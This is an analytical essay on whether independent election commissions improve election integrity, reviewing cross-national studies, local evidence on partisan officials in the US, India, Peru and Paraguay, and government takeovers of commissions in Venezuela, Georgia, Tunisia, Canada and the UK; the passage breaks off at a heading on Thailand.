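A constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law, so a commission written into it might be freer and run better elections. Langford and colleagues tested this with data on 153 countries from 1950 to 2019. They used a separate dataset on elections to measure whether there was widespread concern that an election would not be free and fair, and whether there was widespread violence around it. They held constant the independence of the courts, income, trade and how long the country had been a democracy or a non-democracy.

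The table below converts their results into changes in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For example, if the chance of widespread concern is 50 percent, cutting the odds by 46 percent reduces it to about 35 percent. For autonomy and capacity, the figures show the change associated with one extra point on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

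| | Concern about fairness | Concern, each country compared with itself | Violence | Violence, each country compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight in the constitution | −13% | −31% | +75%* | −46% |
| Autonomy | −46%* | −44%* | +4% | +1% |
| Capacity | −20%* | −8% | −11% | −14% |

Langford and colleagues found that constitutional status had no significant effect on concerns about fairness. Greater autonomy was associated with much less concern, even when they compared each country only with itself. The link between capacity and concern did not hold in that comparison. They conclude that only capacity is associated with greater confidence in elections, but their regression tables show a stronger link for autonomy.

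The average for violence obscures a difference between democracies and non-democracies. In democracies, the estimated chance of widespread violence was about 55 percent with a completely subservient commission and about 44 percent with one of average autonomy. In non-democracies, it was about 22 percent in both cases. One possible reason is that when a government bans or frightens off its rivals, there is little election violence however independent the commission is.

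Langford and colleagues also tested the three legal models directly and found no significant effect on concern or violence. The test included only 268 elections because the data on legal models covered just three years. For each step towards the independent model, their estimate is compatible with anything from a 31 percent fall in the odds of concern to a 90 percent rise, so the result does not show that the legal model has no effect.

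### Why the regional and global findings differ

The studies' results differ partly because they measured independence differently. Hartlyn and colleagues found a large positive effect in Latin America for commissions that appeared free of party control when they took office. When they used a score based only on the law, they found no general benefit, which matches the global studies.

The results also depend on which countries are studied. A worldwide sample includes established democracies like Sweden, which make the governmental model look good. When Birch and Van Ham left out the established democracies, the relationship between formal independence and integrity became positive but was still not statistically significant. Latin America has few established democracies, so a study of the region mostly compares young democracies with each other.

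Van Ham and Lindberg (2015), in *When Guardians Matter Most*, asked when a commission's design affects the integrity of elections. If the effect depends on context, a single worldwide average combines countries where the law helps with countries where it makes no difference. Sweden's civil servants would probably run clean elections under any of the three models, so a new legal structure could add little. Rulers who ignore other laws will also ignore one that protects the commission. Such a law is most likely to help where politicians are tempted to interfere but generally obey written rules. The Latin American finding that appointment rules helped only where corruption was low fits the point about rulers who ignore the law.

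Rough classification may also hide real effects. *Building Better Electoral Management?*, an early conference version of work by Van Ham and Garnett, suggests that dividing countries into three models is too crude. The independent model includes commissions of judges, of party nominees and of people the president picked personally, and there is no reason to expect them all to behave alike. Countries can also be misclassified. Langford and colleagues' table of Asian countries lists South Korea under the governmental model, though another column shows that its constitution provides for an independent commission. Van Ham and Garnett surveyed more than 50 electoral management bodies in 2016 and 2017 about how they were organised, and built a more detailed typology from the replies.

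Their later work explains how the law can matter and still show almost no effect in a global study. The law influences how freely a commission can act, which in turn influences the election. Democratic Audit's *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* (2019) summarises the findings that elections had significantly higher integrity when commissions could operate independently of the government, but that this independence was "only weakly related" to institutional design.

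A new law can improve election integrity by increasing a commission's autonomy, but if either step is weak, the total effect can be very small. Suppose a law raises autonomy by half a point on the scale from 0 to 4. Using Birch and Van Ham's estimate, integrity would then rise by about 0.16 points on its own four-point scale. That would be worthwhile, especially if the reform cost little, but it would be hard to detect among the other differences between countries. Because the effect depends on both steps, the researchers recommend legal reform as one of several measures.

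### Countries adopt commissions because their elections are in trouble

Countries with a history of electoral fraud have more reason to take elections away from a ministry than countries whose elections are already trusted. Birch and Van Ham point out that many of the commissions in their sample became formally independent in response to problems with elections. This pattern, which researchers call selection, can make a useful reform look harmful because the countries that adopt it often had worse elections to begin with.

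An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Five countries have honest civil services and score 3.5 on the integrity scale, so they leave elections to a ministry. Five others score 1.5, create independent commissions in response and improve to 2. Every commission helped, but a researcher who compares the two groups afterwards will find that the countries with commissions score 1.5 points lower.

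When Langford and colleagues compared countries with each other, the odds of election violence were 75 percent higher where the constitution provided for independent oversight. When they compared each country with itself over time, the link disappeared, and the estimate pointed towards less violence. Countries with violent elections were probably more likely to write a commission into their constitutions, which would explain the difference between countries. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison within countries used about half as many elections and its estimate was very imprecise.

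Selection can also make independent commissions look more effective than they are. Hartlyn and colleagues found that richer countries in Latin America tended to have more independent commissions, so in a simple comparison the benefits of wealth could look like effects of the commission. Their estimates hold income constant, which reduces this problem. A government may also make its commission independent because it already intends to hold honest elections, and the commission would then get credit for the politicians' decision.

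Comparing the same country before and after it adopts an independent commission would address the selection problem. But so few countries change their legal model, and the classifications cover so few years, that Birch and Van Ham had to leave the legal model out of their comparisons within countries. The finding that formal independence makes no difference therefore rests largely on comparisons between countries, where selection biases the results most.

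Actual autonomy changes more often, so researchers can track it within a country, which makes the evidence for its effect stronger. But these comparisons cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. When a dictatorship falls, the new government may free the commission from its control, stop jailing journalists and appoint honest judges, all within a few years. Birch and Van Ham controlled for courts, media and civil society, but only on coarse three-point scales, which probably missed part of their influence. Langford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the autonomy of commissions and the independence of courts, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of a free commission from that of a state that generally respects its own laws.

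Clean elections may also lead to independent commissions, because a party that won power honestly didn't need a corrupt commission and has less reason to keep one. Langford and colleagues leave open whether independent commissions help to build stable democracies, stable democracies create independent commissions, or both. Hartlyn and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects. They assessed each commission at the time its members took office and found that the type of commission still mattered after accounting for the country's level of democracy the year before.

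### When the same experts judge the commission and the election

Birch and Van Ham took their ratings of both commission autonomy and election integrity from V-Dem's country experts. Because these experts know how each election turned out, a stolen election could lead them to rate the commission as less autonomous and vote buying as more common, even if the commission had nothing to do with the vote buying. V-Dem's statistical model cannot fully correct for an impression that several experts share. Comparing the same country over time does not solve the problem either, since a scandal worsens both ratings in the same year.

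Researchers can reduce this problem by taking the two measures from different people. Langford and colleagues did so and found that greater autonomy was still associated with less concern about fairness. However, a biased commission is a good reason to worry about fairness, so their outcome partly measures how people see the commission. Hartlyn and colleagues used observers' reports to assess the elections and judged the commissions separately. But they knew how each election had turned out, which could have made them more likely to see one-party control where an election had gone badly.

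Another measurement problem arises when researchers control for a country's level of democracy, which they do because democracies tend to have both freer commissions and cleaner elections. V-Dem's electoral democracy index, often called the polyarchy index, includes its Clean Elections Index, which in turn includes the autonomy rating. Using the democracy index as a control therefore removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

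*Do Formal rules matter?* (Nascimento, 2026) covers 157 national elections and uses two sets of regressions. The first estimates how legal rules affect autonomy in practice, and the second estimates how the rules and autonomy together affect election integrity, scored from 0 to 100. Both include the polyarchy index. The autonomy ratings come from V-Dem and the integrity scores from the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey, which has a separate panel of experts, so the study largely avoids having the same people rate both.

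The key result is unusable because the text and the table disagree. In the text, each additional point of autonomy is associated with 6.04 more points of integrity, a highly significant effect, but that number does not appear in the table. The table's labels also seem to be shifted by one row. For example, 5.34 is the effect of income on autonomy in the table, but the effect of the democracy index in the text. Moving the labels back makes the table match the text on how legal rules affect autonomy, but it also makes the effect of autonomy on integrity −2.32, which is not statistically significant.

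Even a correct table would be hard to interpret, because the democracy index already includes the autonomy rating. Nascimento's legal rules and controls explain 84 percent of the differences in autonomy between countries, but this overlap makes that result less impressive. It also affects the estimate for integrity. With the labels corrected, going from the lowest possible democracy score to the highest is associated with a gain of about 72 points in integrity. The autonomy estimate then covers only what autonomy adds among countries with the same democracy score, so a figure near zero, or even a negative one, would not show that autonomy doesn't help.

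Leaving democracy out of the model would create the opposite error, because the commission's estimated effect would then include the effects of a free press and honest courts. Researchers can instead remove the election ratings from the democracy index before using it, or control for its other parts separately. Birch and Van Ham took the second approach by including separate ratings of the courts, the media and civil society.

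## Does it change results when partisans run the polls?

Partisan or biased officials shifted the vote by a point or two in some places, but the most careful American study found no measurable effect. Both findings come from research within single countries, where chance, or something close to it, decided who ran the polls. This avoids the main weakness of comparisons between countries, where freer commissions tend to come with freer courts and a freer press. Two polling stations in the same Indian constituency share the same courts, newspapers and election law. If a lottery sends them different officers and the votes then differ by more than luck would explain, the officers are the likely cause. Researchers can also use vote counts instead of experts' impressions. But the polling stations in each study are under the same national or state authorities, so these studies measure the effect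 of local staff and not of the people at the top.

### How Americans choose their election officials

No national commission runs elections in the United States. In many states, voters elect the chief election official, a secretary of state who runs as a party's candidate. In others, the governor or legislature appoints the chief official, or a board does the job.

Local officials do most of the practical work of running elections, usually at county level, although cities and towns have important duties in ten states, mostly in the Northeast. Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson (2023), in *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?*, reviewed state laws and found that in 32 states, at least some places hold partisan elections for a local official with election duties. In 21 of those states, these officials are the only or main local election administrators. Elsewhere, they share the work with a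 board, or the officials are appointed or run without a party label. These officials have many titles, including auditor and probate judge, but are usually called "clerks" for short.

Other advanced democracies don't let partisans run the polls, and experts distrust the practice. In a survey of experts on whether election officials were impartial, the United States ranked 31st of 34 wealthy countries, ahead of only Hungary, Mexico and Turkey.

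A clerk who wanted to help a party could put polling stations where its supporters live, strike the other side's voters from the roll, or be strict with borderline postal ballots. How much of this local officials can do depends on the state. County clerks in Nevada register voters, maintain the roll, choose the polling places and buy the voting equipment. Alabama's probate judges don't handle registration, and they share decisions about polling places and equipment with the county commission.

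### Counties where the race for clerk was almost a tie

Democratic clerks mostly serve in counties that vote Democratic anyway, so a simple comparison of counties shows little about what the clerks do. Ferrer and colleagues therefore looked at counties where the race for clerk was very close. A county where the Democrat won 50.3 percent of the vote is probably much like one where the Democrat won 49.7 percent, except that a Democrat runs elections in the first and a Republican in the second. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the equation is

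V = a + τD + f(M) + e

where V is the Democratic share of the county's vote at the next presidential election, D is 1 if a Democrat won the race for clerk and 0 if a Republican did, M is the margin in that race, and e is everything else. The function f allows V to rise or fall smoothly as Democrats get more popular. What remains is τ, the sudden jump at the point where control of the office changes hands. If clerks help their own party, τ should be positive.

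Ferrer and colleagues collected the results of 5,880 clerk elections held in 1,313 counties between 1998 and 2018. Their estimate uses only close elections, 408 of them in the main version. To reduce noise, they predicted each county's presidential vote from its vote four years earlier and analysed only the difference between the actual and predicted votes. They also checked that the two groups of counties were similar before the clerk took office.

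The main estimate of τ was 0.0 percentage points. Three other versions, which used a wider or narrower definition of a close race or a different weighting, gave 0.3, 0.0 and −1.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Turnout, waiting times, the number of polling places, and the rates at which officials rejected provisional ballots and removed people from the roll were also nearly the same under both parties. The pattern held in each presidential election from 2004 to 2020.

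Ferrer and colleagues' best guess is an advantage of less than 0.4 points for the clerk's party, but their main estimate is compatible with anything from a 1.4-point advantage to a 1.4-point disadvantage. Several recent presidential elections were decided by states with margins smaller than 1.4 points, and Ferrer and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a small bias that tips a close race.

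Earlier American research had found more evidence of partisanship. Kimball, Kropf and Battles studied provisional ballots, which people cast when their eligibility is in doubt. They found that the numbers cast and counted in 2004 depended partly on whether the local official and the local voters leaned towards the same party. In a 2013 study of Wisconsin, Burden and colleagues found lower turnout where an appointed Republican official served a mostly Democratic electorate. Ferrer and colleagues object that none of the earlier studies could fully account for differences between places with Democratic and Republican officials. They also tested whether partisan clerks discourage voting where the other party has the majority, as these findings suggest. Turnout in Republican counties with Democratic clerks was within about 0.2 points of turnout in similar counties with Republican clerks.

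For elected clerks, this is good evidence against the earlier findings. It is weaker evidence against Burden's result, which concerned appointed officials, because the close-election method leaves them out. Ferrer and colleagues also could not find results for 269 of the 1,582 counties that elect partisan clerks. The missing counties are more often Southern and have larger Black and Hispanic populations, and fears of officials keeping people from voting have long centred on such counties.

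Ferrer and colleagues think partisan clerks run neutral elections more likely because people who run elections for a living agree on how to do it than because they fear losing the next race for clerk. In surveys, Democratic and Republican clerks are closer to each other on many questions, including early voting, than ordinary Democrats and Republicans are. Fear of losing does not seem to be the main reason, because in Indiana, which limits clerks to two terms in a row, clerks did not help their party more in their last term than in their first. That test had only 75 cases, though, so it could easily have missed a modest change. Clerks may also lack the means to tilt a result. If a polling station closes, many of its voters find another way to vote, and measures that make voting easier often bring in new voters of both parties.

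### A lottery for polling officers in India

India provides a cleaner experiment because the government actually draws lots. Neggers (2018), in *Enfranchising Your Own?*, studied the 2014 parliamentary election in two districts of Bihar, a poor state of about 100 million people. The districts had 5,561 polling stations and 5.6 million registered voters.

Polling officers in India are mostly schoolteachers, clerks and other state employees. In the week before the election, a computer program sorts them into teams, usually of four or five. It assigns each team to a station just before the teams set out, so nobody knows far in advance who will work where. Bihar adopted the system in 2004, largely to stop "booth capturing", in which a party's men take over a polling station. The rest of the country later adopted it too.

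In Bihar, Muslims and Yadavs, a lower-caste Hindu group, mostly support a coalition led by the RJD, while upper-caste Hindus mostly support one led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). By chance, about a third of the polling teams included at least one Muslim or Yadav officer. In *How Does Polling Officer Identity Affect Election Outcomes?*, a summary for general readers, Neggers reports that having such an officer shifted the margin between the two coalitions by 2.5 percentage points towards the RJD. The RJD's votes rose by 4.9 percent and the BJP's fell by 4.2 percent, while turnout did not change.

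Much of the effect seems to come from the identity check. Before anyone can vote, an officer has to match them to the electoral roll. A government voter card usually settles the matter. People without one can show other documents, but the rules for these are less familiar, and the officer has to make a judgement. Three pieces of evidence point to this step:

- Neggers read officers a description of a person trying to vote and varied only the name. Officers were 10 percentage points more likely to expect that the person would be allowed to vote if the name came from their own group.
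- The shift in votes was concentrated where fewer people had voter cards. In the working-paper version, *Enfranchising Your Own?* (2017), it shrank by about half a point for each extra percentage point of voters with cards, and was no longer significant where nearly everyone had one.
- In a survey of people who had gone to vote, those who were neither Muslim nor Yadav were more likely to get through without a card if the whole team was also neither. With a card, the difference disappeared.

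The evidence for the second finding is weaker than for the main result because the lottery did not decide who had voter cards. Places with few cards may differ in other ways, such as literacy, although Neggers got similar results after allowing for some of these differences.

The 2.5-point difference shows that the officers' identity matters, but not which teams were fair. Teams without minority officers may have let ineligible people from their own group vote, or mixed teams may have turned away eligible voters. Neggers could not tell which. Either way, the practical advice is to leave officers less to decide, for example by getting a voter card to everyone.

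The effect could also change who wins. According to the American Economic Association's *Bias at the polls* (2018), about 7 percent of recent national and state contests in Bihar would have had a different winner if every station had had a minority officer. That figure assumes the two districts are typical of the state.

The bias appeared even though India's Election Commission has constitutional protection from the government and these officers were civil servants on loan, not party workers. The lottery stopped parties from placing friendly officers where they would be most useful, but it could not correct the imbalance in the pool of officers. Muslims and Yadavs filled only 8 to 9 percent of the posts in the two districts, so most stations had none.

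The effect in Bihar looks much larger than the American one partly because the two studies use different units. Neggers measured the gap between two coalitions, while Ferrer and colleagues measured one party's share. When votes move from one side to the other, the gap changes by twice as much as the share, so Bihar's 2.5 points of margin are roughly 1.25 points of share. The uncertainty range of the main American estimate just includes an effect of that size, though a version using 696 elections narrowly excludes it. The evidence that American clerks are less biased than Bihar's polling officers is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

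### Party agents at the polling station

Many countries let parties send their own people into polling stations to watch or help run them. In *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation*, Ascencio and Rueda (2019) found that parties in Mexico did better where their own representatives were present, and that turnout was higher there too. One likely reason is that officials read voters' names aloud, so a party that has paid people to vote can have its representative note who turned up.

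Studies of partisan poll watchers can mislead because parties send watchers where they already have supporters. A recent study of Peru's presidential runoffs in 2011, 2016 and 2021, Pardo's *The Effect of Partisan Poll Watchers in Presidential Runoff Elections*, shows how serious this problem can be. In the raw figures, a party seems to gain a lot from having the only watcher in the room. The margin was about 11 points better for the eventual winner where only the winner's party had a watcher, and about 19 points better for the loser where only the loser's party had one.

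Peruvians vote in schools, where officials assign them to classrooms mostly by surname, so neighbouring classrooms should have similar voters. When Pardo compared classrooms within the same school and adjusted for how each had voted in the first round, the gains fell to 0.3 and 0.4 points. Nearly all of the apparent effect had come from parties choosing where to send their watchers.

Where both parties had a watcher, the margin was the same as where neither did. The count took about a minute longer, and officials declared slightly fewer ballots void. Turnout did not change. This looks more like watchers arguing over badly marked ballots than like fraud, although Pardo cannot tell whether a lone watcher corrects officials' mistakes or persuades them to make new ones.

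Pardo points out that the 0.4-point gain is larger than the 0.2-point margin that decided the runoffs in 2016 and 2021. But the gain applies only in classrooms where just one party had a watcher. In 2021 the losing party had the only watcher in 13 percent of classrooms and the winning party in 5 percent. The net effect nationwide was roughly 0.03 points in the loser's favour, far too little to change the result even in that election. It would have mattered if one party had covered every classroom and its rival none.

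*Getting a seat at the table* (Duarte and Carrizosa, 2025) examines that kind of imbalance in Paraguay, where the poll workers themselves represent parties. They are supposed to monitor each other, but some parties cannot find enough people for every booth. Duarte and Carrizosa use the nearly random distribution of voters across booths in the 2018 general election to estimate that partisan poll workers cut an opposing party's vote share by up to 1.1 percentage points. The effect may be larger than in Peru because these workers run the count, while Peru's watchers can only object to it.

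### What local studies can say about a captured national commission

Despite the American result, it may matter who controls a national commission. A county clerk works under state law and a state election authority, and most of the states that Ferrer and colleagues studied legally require poll workers from both parties. The rules for who may stand, what the ballot looks like and which votes count come mainly from people above the clerk, whereas national commissions often write such rules themselves.

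Johnson (2026), in *Why Election Governance Matters*, a brief for the reform group Election Reformers Network, makes a similar distinction within the United States. Johnson sees little sign of manipulation in routine administration, where detailed procedures leave officials few choices, but worries about secretaries of state and boards, who have more discretion. In 2024, for example, Ohioans voted on whether to let an independent commission draw electoral districts. The secretary of state, a Republican, wrote a ballot summary saying the commission would be "required to gerrymander". The proposal lost, and Johnson thinks the wording was probably the reason. That is plausible, but there was no vote with a neutral summary for comparison. The study of clerks did not cover state officials, so it provides no evidence about cases like this.

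Unlike national bias, local bias also tends to cancel out. If each party ran counties with half of the voters and every clerk gave their own party one extra point, the national result would not change. A national commission under one party's control that gave the government an extra point everywhere would shift the result by a full point. In Ukraine, parties hold seats on the committees that run elections, and research cited by Ferrer and colleagues found that control of a committee gave the controlling party a few extra percentage points.

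Rivals can balance each other within a national commission too. Estévez, Magar and Rosas examined how members of Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute voted in *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance*. The members were supposed to be independent experts, but they behaved as "party watchdogs". The institute nevertheless had an excellent reputation for running clean elections. As with Peru's watchers, partisanship seems to do less harm when the other side is also present. In a captured commission, the other side is absent or can always be outvoted.

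Averages can also hide rare sabotage. If 49 out of 50 clerks are fair and the last one shifts the vote in their county by 10 points, the average effect is 0.2 points, too small for the American study to distinguish from zero. But in a county with 200,000 voters, that clerk has done the equivalent of switching 20,000 votes from one party to the other, enough to decide a close statewide race. Ferrer and colleagues say they cannot rule out such cases.

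Some kinds of sabotage would not appear in the vote shares, such as a clerk counting honestly and then refusing to certify the result. All the clerks in the study also won office by 2018, before the fight over the 2020 presidential result made election administration a much more partisan subject. If Ferrer and colleagues are right that clerks are neutral mainly because they agree about how to run elections, that neutrality could fade as people with different views win the job.

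## How do governments take over election commissions?

Governments usually take over election commissions by lawful means. A party with a parliamentary majority can fill vacant seats with its supporters, change how parliament elects commissioners, remove some of the commission's duties or set its priorities. A president who rules by decree can replace every member at once. Governments also dismiss commissioners and cut commissions' budgets. Nearly all give a respectable reason, so outsiders often cannot tell a takeover from a reform at the time. Commissions also make honest mistakes, and losing parties sometimes blame them for fair defeats.

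### Filling the seats: Venezuela

Venezuela's 1999 constitution sets demanding rules for choosing the five members of the National Electoral Council. Members serve seven years and may not have ties to political organisations. Civic groups nominate three of them, university faculties of law and politics nominate one, and a group of state watchdogs nominates the last. Two-thirds of the National Assembly must then approve the nominees, so a government with a smaller majority should need opposition votes.

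However, the constitution did not say what happens when the assembly cannot reach two-thirds. In 2003 the Supreme Court decided that it could fill the seats itself if the assembly failed to. It did so again in December 2014, when the governing socialists had a majority but not two-thirds. By then the government's allies dominated the court, and the court gave four of the five seats to people close to the government. The ruling party no longer had to bargain with the opposition, because friendly judges would fill the seats if the assembly deadlocked.

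In 2021 Venezuela's government-controlled assembly appointed an electoral council with two members from the opposition side. European Union observers called it the most balanced council in 20 years. But its pro-government members resigned in June 2023, five years before their terms ended, and in August the assembly chose a new council led by Elvis Amoroso. As comptroller-general, Amoroso had just confirmed a 15-year ban on holding office for María Corina Machado, the most popular opposition politician. Two of the new members again had links to the opposition, but the other three could outvote them.

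On the night of the presidential election in July 2024, the council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51 percent of the vote, against 44 percent for Edmundo González, who was standing in Machado's place. It never published the results by polling station. Opposition witnesses had collected the tally sheets printed by the voting machines, and the opposition posted copies from more than 80 percent of the machines online. On those sheets, González had about 67 percent of the vote and Maduro about 30. A United Nations panel examined a small sample of the sheets and found that they had the security features of the originals. The Carter Center, which had sent observers at the council's invitation, said the election could not be considered democratic.

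The government said hackers had attacked the system that transmits the results, and in August the Supreme Court confirmed Maduro's victory. An attack could explain a delay of hours or days, but not the council's failure to publish anything in the following months, since every machine had also printed its result on paper. Maduro began a new term in January 2025. American forces captured him a year later, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

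### Changing how members are elected: Georgia

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, rewrote the rules for electing the Central Election Commission. The commission has up to 17 members. Parties in parliament name up to nine, and parliament elects the other eight, who include the chair and are supposed to be non-partisan. After a disputed election in 2020, the European Union brokered a deal between the government and several opposition parties, which led to new rules in 2021. Parliament has since changed those rules twice.

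| Rules from | Who nominates the eight | First vote | If the first vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The president | Two-thirds of parliament (100 of 150) | More rounds, ending with a simple majority, but anyone elected by less than two-thirds serves only six months |
| 2023 | The speaker of parliament | Simple majority (76), for five years | – |
| 2024 | The speaker of parliament | Three-fifths (90) | Simple majority, for five years |

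The 2021 rules let the government eventually install its own candidate, but only for six months at a time, which gave it a reason to look for someone the opposition could accept. Under the 2024 rules, a party with 76 seats has little reason to bargain for 90 votes, because it can lose the first ballot and then elect its candidate for the same five-year term, even though these rules look stricter than those of 2023. The default rule, which applies when the parties fail to agree, can therefore matter more than the majority required on the first ballot.

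The Venice Commission (2024) had welcomed the return of a higher threshold in principle, but warned that the fallback would let the ruling party choose the non-partisan members and the chair on its own. Parliament passed the draft without changes in February 2024, with 81 votes. The president vetoed it, but parliament overrode the veto with 78 votes. ISFED, a Georgian election-monitoring group, objected that the law increased a single party's influence over the commission.

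Irakli Kobakhidze, one of Georgian Dream's leaders and later prime minister, defended election by 76 votes as the "most rational procedure", according to Agenda.ge, a Georgian news site. He said the rules agreed in 2021 could stop the commission from working properly. The authorities also told the Venice Commission that the two-thirds rule had failed. Deadlock is a real danger, since a two-thirds rule lets the opposition block every candidate, but this only justifies having a fallback. The short appointments of 2021 already kept the seats filled, and the risk of deadlock is not a reason to give a five-year term to someone elected without any opposition votes.

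Georgian Dream also changed how the commission makes decisions, according to ODIHR's *Georgia, Parliamentary Elections, 26 October 2024* (2024), the final report of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's election observers. Some decisions had needed two-thirds of all members. Under the 2024 amendments, if a vote falls short, the commission can vote again in the same session and decide by simple majority. The eight non-partisan members then need only one party nominee to reach a majority of nine out of 17. Parliament also abolished the post of deputy chair, which had belonged to an opposition nominee. Members of the small party Girchi voted for Georgian Dream's candidate for chair, and in return Georgian Dream backed their bill to end gender quotas for parliamentary candidates.

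Georgian Dream officially received about 54 percent of the vote in Georgia's October 2024 election. ODIHR found that the election commission had prepared efficiently, trained its staff and published its decisions promptly. Opposition members of the commission complained that the majority kept information from them, and they often abstained on contentious decisions, which then passed by a simple majority. After the vote, parties and observers filed more than 1,200 complaints. District commissions dismissed most of them after limited investigation, and the courts upheld most of those dismissals with little scrutiny.

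None of this shows that the commission falsified the count. Officials had to count the paper ballots by hand, and many of the worst problems, such as pressure on public employees and party workers filming voters, did not depend on the commission. The evidence against the commission is stronger on complaints, because it failed to investigate conduct that mostly helped the ruling party. Globalnews.ge quotes the president of the International Republican Institute, an American group that sent observers, as saying that the commission and the courts "functioned as arms of the ruling party". Georgian Dream's leaders said ODIHR's report confirmed that the election was democratic, but EDMO's *OSCE/ODIHR Election Observation Mission estimates over 30% compromise in vote secrecy* disputes this.

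JAMnews' *Georgia's new amendments to Election Code* (2026) reported in early November that the Georgian government planned to restrict the right to challenge results and to change the powers of the election administration. According to the news site Geotimes (2026), Kobakhidze replied that the bill restricts nothing, that it simplifies procedures now that voting is electronic, and that parties can still appeal the result of every polling station.

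### Replacing the commission by decree: Tunisia

Tunisia's Independent High Authority for Elections was one of the main achievements of the 2011 revolution. Under the 2014 constitution, parliament elected its nine members for single six-year terms, a third of them every two years. The authority ran the 2019 presidential election, won by Kais Saied, a law professor without a party.

Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in July 2021, began to rule by decree that September and dissolved parliament in March 2022. In April he issued a decree that cut the election commission to seven members and let him appoint them all. He would choose three from former commissioners, three from lists of judges and one from a list of computer specialists. The lists of judges were a weak safeguard, because he had replaced the country's top judicial council with a temporary one two months earlier.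 In May he appointed the new members and removed the existing chair, Nabil Baffoun, who had publicly criticised his plans.

Baffoun said the election commission now belonged to the president, and opposition parties agreed. The Venice Commission advised Tunisia to repeal the decree, pointing out that it conflicted with the constitution. Saied responded by declaring the Venice Commission's members unwelcome in Tunisia. He has defended his rule by decree as lawful and necessary to rescue the country from a corrupt and paralysed political class. Many Tunisians disliked the old parliament, but the election commission was among the institutions that had worked, and it had counted the votes that elected Saied.

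The effect is easiest to see in Tunisia's presidential election of October 2024. The commission could protect President Saied by keeping rivals off the ballot, without needing to falsify the count. Seventeen people applied to run, and the commission accepted three, including Saied. The Administrative Court ordered it to put three more back on the ballot. The commission refused, saying the court had missed the 48-hour legal deadline for sending its judgments. Nine days before the vote, parliament took election disputes away from that court. One of Saied's two remaining opponents, Ayachi Zammel, spent the campaign in jail. Saied won a new five-year term with about 91 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 29 percent.

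### Narrowing the remit: Canada

In 2014, Canada's Conservative government tried to reduce the role of the chief electoral officer without replacing the person in the post. Pierre Poilievre, then the minister for democratic reform, introduced the Fair Elections Act that February. The bill allowed the officer to inform the public only about practical matters, such as where and how to vote, which would have ended campaigns to encourage voting. It moved the official who investigates breaches of election law from Elections Canada, the agency under the chief electoral officer, to the federal prosecutor's office. It also ended "vouching", which allowed one voter to confirm the identity of another who had no documents.

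Marc Mayrand, the chief electoral officer, warned that the bill would stop some eligible people from voting, and more than 150 academics signed an open letter against it. Critics also suspected the bill was revenge, because Elections Canada had pursued the Conservatives over their spending in the 2006 campaign. Poilievre answered that parties were better than officials at motivating voters and that turnout had fallen since the agency began to advertise. He also said that investigators would be more independent outside the agency, which was defensible, since the agency that applies a law need not also investigate breaches of it.

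The government softened the bill before it passed in June 2014, keeping a limited form of vouching and relaxing the limits on what the chief electoral officer could say. The Conservatives lost the election of October 2015, and turnout rose from 61 to 68 percent. The law may still have kept some people from voting, but it did not keep the Conservatives in office, if that was its aim.

A 2018 Liberal law moved the investigator back, restored fuller vouching and lifted the limits on public education. It kept the 2014 act's single ten-year term for the chief electoral officer, which many would count as a protection. The episode looks more like weakening a commission than capturing it, because the government never gained control of the agency's decisions. V-Dem's experts still gave Canada 3.66 out of 4 for autonomy in 2020.

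### Directing its priorities: the United Kingdom

The Elections Act 2022 gave British ministers a gentler form of influence over the Electoral Commission, which regulates party finance. *Democracy in danger*, a report for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (Hawley and Parrett-Jung, 2025), explains that a minister can write a "strategy and policy statement" setting out the government's priorities for elections and the commission's role in achieving them. The commission must "have regard" to the statement, which means it has to consider it but not obey it, and must report each year on what it has done in response.

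The House of Lords won some safeguards while the bill was in parliament. Ministers must consult on a statement, both houses must approve it, and it may not refer to an investigation of a particular person. In its first statement, which took effect in early 2024, the Conservative government asked the commission to focus on preventing voter fraud, including through the new requirement that voters show identification.

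Almost everyone with a formal role in overseeing the commission objected to the power, including the responsible parliamentary committee. Lord Evans, who chaired the government's advisory committee on ethical standards at the time, compared it to "giving a toddler a gun". Ministers replied that other regulators follow a policy framework set by the government and parliament. They also said that some MPs had lost confidence in the commission, which had investigated the Conservatives' spending in the 2015 campaign.

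In *Electoral Oversight under Government Control*, Eisler (2022) rejects a better defence, which holds that ministers may have the stronger claim to direct election policy because voters can remove a government but not a commission, and that the commission was only defending its own power. He argues that ministers have authority over other policies because they won a fair election, so they cannot use that authority to shape the rules by which voters judge them. He compares this to the rule against judges deciding cases in which they have a stake.

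Evidence that the statement did harm is limited. Hawley and Parrett-Jung blame it for a fall in the UK's V-Dem autonomy score from 3.74 in 2020 to 3.12 in 2024, which took the country from 15th to 49th in the world. But they also say the decline began in 2020, before ministers announced the power in 2021, and V-Dem's experts may also have been reacting to the rest of the 2022 act. A score of 3.12 still roughly corresponds to a commission that is almost always free and impartial. The Conservatives lost heavily in July 2024, a few months after their statement took effect. The more serious worry is that a future government might, for example, make "free speech" the priority and press the commission to be lenient about party funding.

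Labour voted against the statement in opposition, but announced in July 2025 that it would keep the power to issue one and write its own. The Representation of the People Bill, as introduced, left the power in place. In *The Government's Electoral Reform Proposals*, Stanford (2026) considered this a missed opportunity. But in March 2026 Steve Reed, the minister responsible, told parliament that the government would "repeal in full" the power, as quoted in the Electoral Reform Society's *Big win as government commits to restoring independence of Electoral Commission*.

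The repeal is not yet law. It is clause 78 of the bill, and Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, has given notice that she will oppose it, according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*. Picton and Hawley (2026) reported in *Loose ends* that the bill was still in committee in the Lords on 26 November 2026. By then the government had tabled almost 300 amendments to it.

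### When the military's side takes over: Thailand in 2019

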